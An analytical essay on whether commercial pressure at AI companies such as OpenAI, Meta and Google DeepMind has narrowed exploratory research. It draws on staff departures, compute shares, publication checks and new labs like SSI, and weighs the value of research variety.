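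*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compared the vocabulary of pairs of papers and found that computer science papers were becoming more alike, while physics and mathematics papers were not. The trend began before ChatGPT, as researchers converged on deep learning. Companies may have strengthened the trend by offering jobs and cheap models to experiment on, but many researchers would have switched to deep learning anyway because it worked.

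### Subjects that company papers avoid

Companies may also neglect subjects that could embarrass them or that few customers would pay for. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risks in everyday use, such as misinformation, medical use and copyright. About 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers contained at least one.

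The overall gap is small, but companies and universities differ in the subjects they cover. In the keyword search, 0.6% of company papers and 1.5% of university papers dealt with medicine. Companies wrote about accuracy, including false answers and coding errors, twice as often as universities (1.6% against 0.8%). This fits the idea that companies study problems their customers complain about. But the counts are low, with only nine company papers on medicine, and a keyword search misses papers that use other words. Companies may also study a risk without publishing the results, especially if they could be sued over it.

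### The departures from OpenAI

In *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a February 2026 Financial Times report carried by the Irish Times, ten current and former employees said OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers have to ask senior executives for compute, and in the months before the report, those not working on language models often got none, or too little to show whether an idea worked. Image and video teams felt neglected, and OpenAI had ended several projects unrelated to language models.

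The best-known researcher to leave was Jerry Tworek, who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning models. He left in January 2026 after seven years, saying he wanted to do research that was hard to do at OpenAI. He was interested in continuous learning, which would let a model keep learning from new data without losing what it had already learned. People close to Tworek said the company's leaders had refused his requests for more staff and compute.

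Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the employees' account. He said long-term, foundational research still took "the majority of our compute and investment" and included hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves.

Research of all kinds received an estimated 50% to 64% of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Even at 64%, foundational research would have needed at least 78% of research compute to make up a majority of the total, as Chen claims. That is possible if he counts nearly everything except final training runs, which took about a tenth of research compute in 2024. His count would then include a great deal of work on language models. The employees were complaining about research on other things, so both accounts could be accurate.

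The dispute over Tworek's work was also partly scientific. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reportedly thought the existing kind of language model was more promising than Tworek's approach. Even a laboratory with no customers would have to turn down some of its researchers' proposals. But competition probably made OpenAI less patient. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's model on independent tests, Sam Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. One former employee said that companies racing to have the best model every quarter tend to stick to methods they know.

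### Meta and Google DeepMind

Meta's research group, FAIR, once gave small teams the freedom to work on ideas that might never pay off. CNBC's *AI research takes a backseat to profits* (May 2025) describes how this changed, relying largely on accounts from former employees. ChatGPT surprised Meta, and its executives became convinced that language models were the future. From 2024, the group that built Meta's Llama models and AI assistant took compute and staff from FAIR. Research with no clear use for Meta's main business, such as work on drug treatments, became a lower priority.

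Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's AI research lab, FAIR, announced in April 2025 that she was leaving. Kim Hazelwood, who helped manage the lab's computing resources, had already lost her job in a wider round of cuts. Meta said its commitment to FAIR remained strong, and Pineau said exploratory research still had support. In October 2025, Meta cut about 600 more jobs from its AI division, including some at FAIR.

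FAIR still produced unusual work. In June 2025 it published V-JEPA 2, a model that learned from more than a million hours of video to predict what would happen next in a scene. After further training on 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan the movements of a robot arm. So the group had enough compute for at least one large project outside language models.

Focusing on products doesn't seem to have put Meta ahead. Former employees told CNBC that DeepSeek's R1 surprised the company, and that Meta quickly copied some of DeepSeek's methods for Llama 4. Some staff worried that with less experimental work, Meta would always be following its rivals.

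The clearest change at Google DeepMind is in what researchers may publish. CNBC cites a Financial Times report that Demis Hassabis had introduced stricter checks on papers before publication. Strauss and colleagues found that DeepMind published far fewer papers on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023. They suggest that the company was protecting its secrets and had shifted from pure research to developing Google's Gemini models.

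Secrecy makes it harder for others to use what a company learns, even if the company itself still studies many things. OpenAI built ChatGPT on the transformer, which Google had published. With stricter checks on what it published, Google might have kept the idea to itself, and its rivals would have taken longer to find it. Secrecy can also increase the variety of research, because companies that can't copy one another have to try their own ideas, but some will waste time repeating experiments that have already failed elsewhere.

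### A smaller share of a larger budget

Exploratory research can receive a smaller share of a company's compute and still grow. OpenAI's research compute rose from roughly 275,000 to 870,000 H100-equivalents during 2025. If work outside language models had fallen from 20% of that compute to 10% (hypothetical shares), it would still have grown from about 55,000 to 87,000 H100-equivalents.

More compute doesn't necessarily allow more tests, because a test near frontier scale needs more compute as the best models grow. If the compute needed for a convincing test tripled in the same year, the 87,000 would be enough for about half as many tests as the 55,000 had been. Researchers could then be right that they had too little compute to prove anything, even though Chen could point to larger budgets.

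Coakley and colleagues found that the share of purely theoretical papers at the conferences they studied fell from 10% in 2014 to 6% in 2024. But those conferences published ten times as many papers in 2024, so the number of theoretical papers rose from about 120 to about 720.

Three kinds of company records would show which account of OpenAI is closer to the truth:

- compute used each year by projects outside the company's main type of model
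- requests for compute for such projects, with the amount asked for and the amount granted
- papers that researchers wanted to publish, including those the company blocked

If compute for other approaches grew faster than the compute needed for a convincing test, the employees' complaints would mostly reflect a change in status. If it grew more slowly, the company's exploratory research did shrink. The compute audits Lifland proposes could measure how much compute other approaches received. Companies could also release the records after two or three years, when they would be less useful to rivals.

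### Companies with few or no products

Investors have put billions of dollars into research companies that sell little or nothing. The best known is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded with two colleagues in June 2024. It planned to build a safe system more capable than people before selling anything.

余 (2026) reports in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* that Sutskever thinks making language models larger brings diminishing gains. He argues that the models do very well on particular tasks but fail when the setting changes, and he wants to find a learning method closer to the brain's.

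SSI had raised $7 billion by July 2026 but had no revenue, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). That month Nvidia bought a stake, reportedly for another $5 billion. SSI expects the deal to give it ten times as much compute within a year, according to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026).

Outsiders have had little chance to judge SSI's work. Nvidia invested after a rare look at the research, according to IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026). The investment is some evidence of progress, but it also gives Nvidia a customer that had mostly used Google's chips. In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first product might be close. גלעד (2026), in *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה*, says the product is meant to overcome the memory limits of current models and adapt to each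 user in real time. This is close to the continuous learning that Tworek wanted to study at OpenAI.

Yann LeCun, FAIR's founding director, left Meta at the end of 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026. The company works on "world models", which learn to predict how a physical scene will change instead of which word comes next. V-JEPA 2, an early example from LeCun's time at Meta, shows that the approach can work for simple robot tasks, but not that such models can match language models at mathematics or programming.

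These companies are much smaller than the leaders. Before Nvidia's investment, SSI had raised less in total than OpenAI spent on research compute in 2025. But testing a new idea costs less than building a frontier model, and 智东西 found only 33 people on LinkedIn who listed SSI as their employer, so each researcher there may have plenty of compute.

Commercial pressure therefore drives some unusual research out of large companies, and investors hoping for profit fund part of it elsewhere. Sutskever and LeCun could raise large sums on their reputations, but an unknown researcher with an equally good idea probably couldn't. Investors also expect a return eventually. If SSI launches a product, it will have abandoned its original plan after little more than two years.

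### Does variety speed up progress?

Many researchers think that concentrating on one approach has saved time. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that use more compute have repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Language models have since improved greatly with scale, and larger training runs accounted for most of the gains in the best models until early 2025. On this view, spending those years on other designs would mostly have delayed the models that now prove theorems and write software.

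Klinger and colleagues argue, by contrast, that a field with no alternatives has nothing to switch to if its main approach reaches a limit. They add that new methods often combine ideas from different traditions, and a narrow field has fewer to combine. As Acemoglu's work on diversity predicts, a single company has little reason to fund research on alternative approaches.

As a rough estimate, moving 10% of the field's research to other approaches for ten years might slow progress on the main approach by about 5%, or six months over the decade. This assumes that progress is proportional to the square root of the amount of research, because teams duplicate some of one another's work (1 − √0.9 ≈ 5%). A one-in-four chance of finding something worth two years of progress would, on average, make up for the delay. If teams never duplicated work, the delay would be a year, and the chance would have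 to be one in two.

Nobody knows the real odds, but past changes of method give some idea of where new approaches come from.

| Change | Earlier work it depended on | When it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | Neural network methods from the 1950s to the 1980s, long out of favour | About 2012 |
| AlphaGo, which beat a Go champion | Deep reinforcement learning combined with an older method of searching through moves | 2016 |
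| Transformers | Attention, which researchers in Montreal used for translation in 2014 | From 2017 |
| Reasoning models | Reinforcement learning, which DeepMind and OpenAI had used to play games | From late 2024 |

Each of these changes depended on work that began before anyone knew how much it would matter. Deep learning is the strongest example, because a small group kept working on neural networks for decades, partly with Canadian public money, while most of the field worked on other things. But a lack of fast chips and large datasets caused much of the delay, so more varied research in the 1990s might not have brought the breakthrough much sooner. Researchers had also already published the main methods, so others might have rediscovered their value once chips improved.

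Reasoning models are better evidence that commercial pressure has not narrowed research. OpenAI developed them while selling ChatGPT and competing with Google, so a company under commercial pressure can still find a major new method. But OpenAI found this one by applying reinforcement learning, which it already knew well, to its existing language models. It had learned much of what it knew about reinforcement learning when it had no important product and could spend years teaching computers to play games.

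This delay makes the harm from a narrow field hard to see. If companies cut exploratory research around 2023, they could keep improving their models for years with earlier ideas, and progress would slow only when those ideas ran out. Rapid progress in 2026 is therefore good evidence that concentrating on language models has worked so far, but weak evidence that the field will find its next approach quickly.
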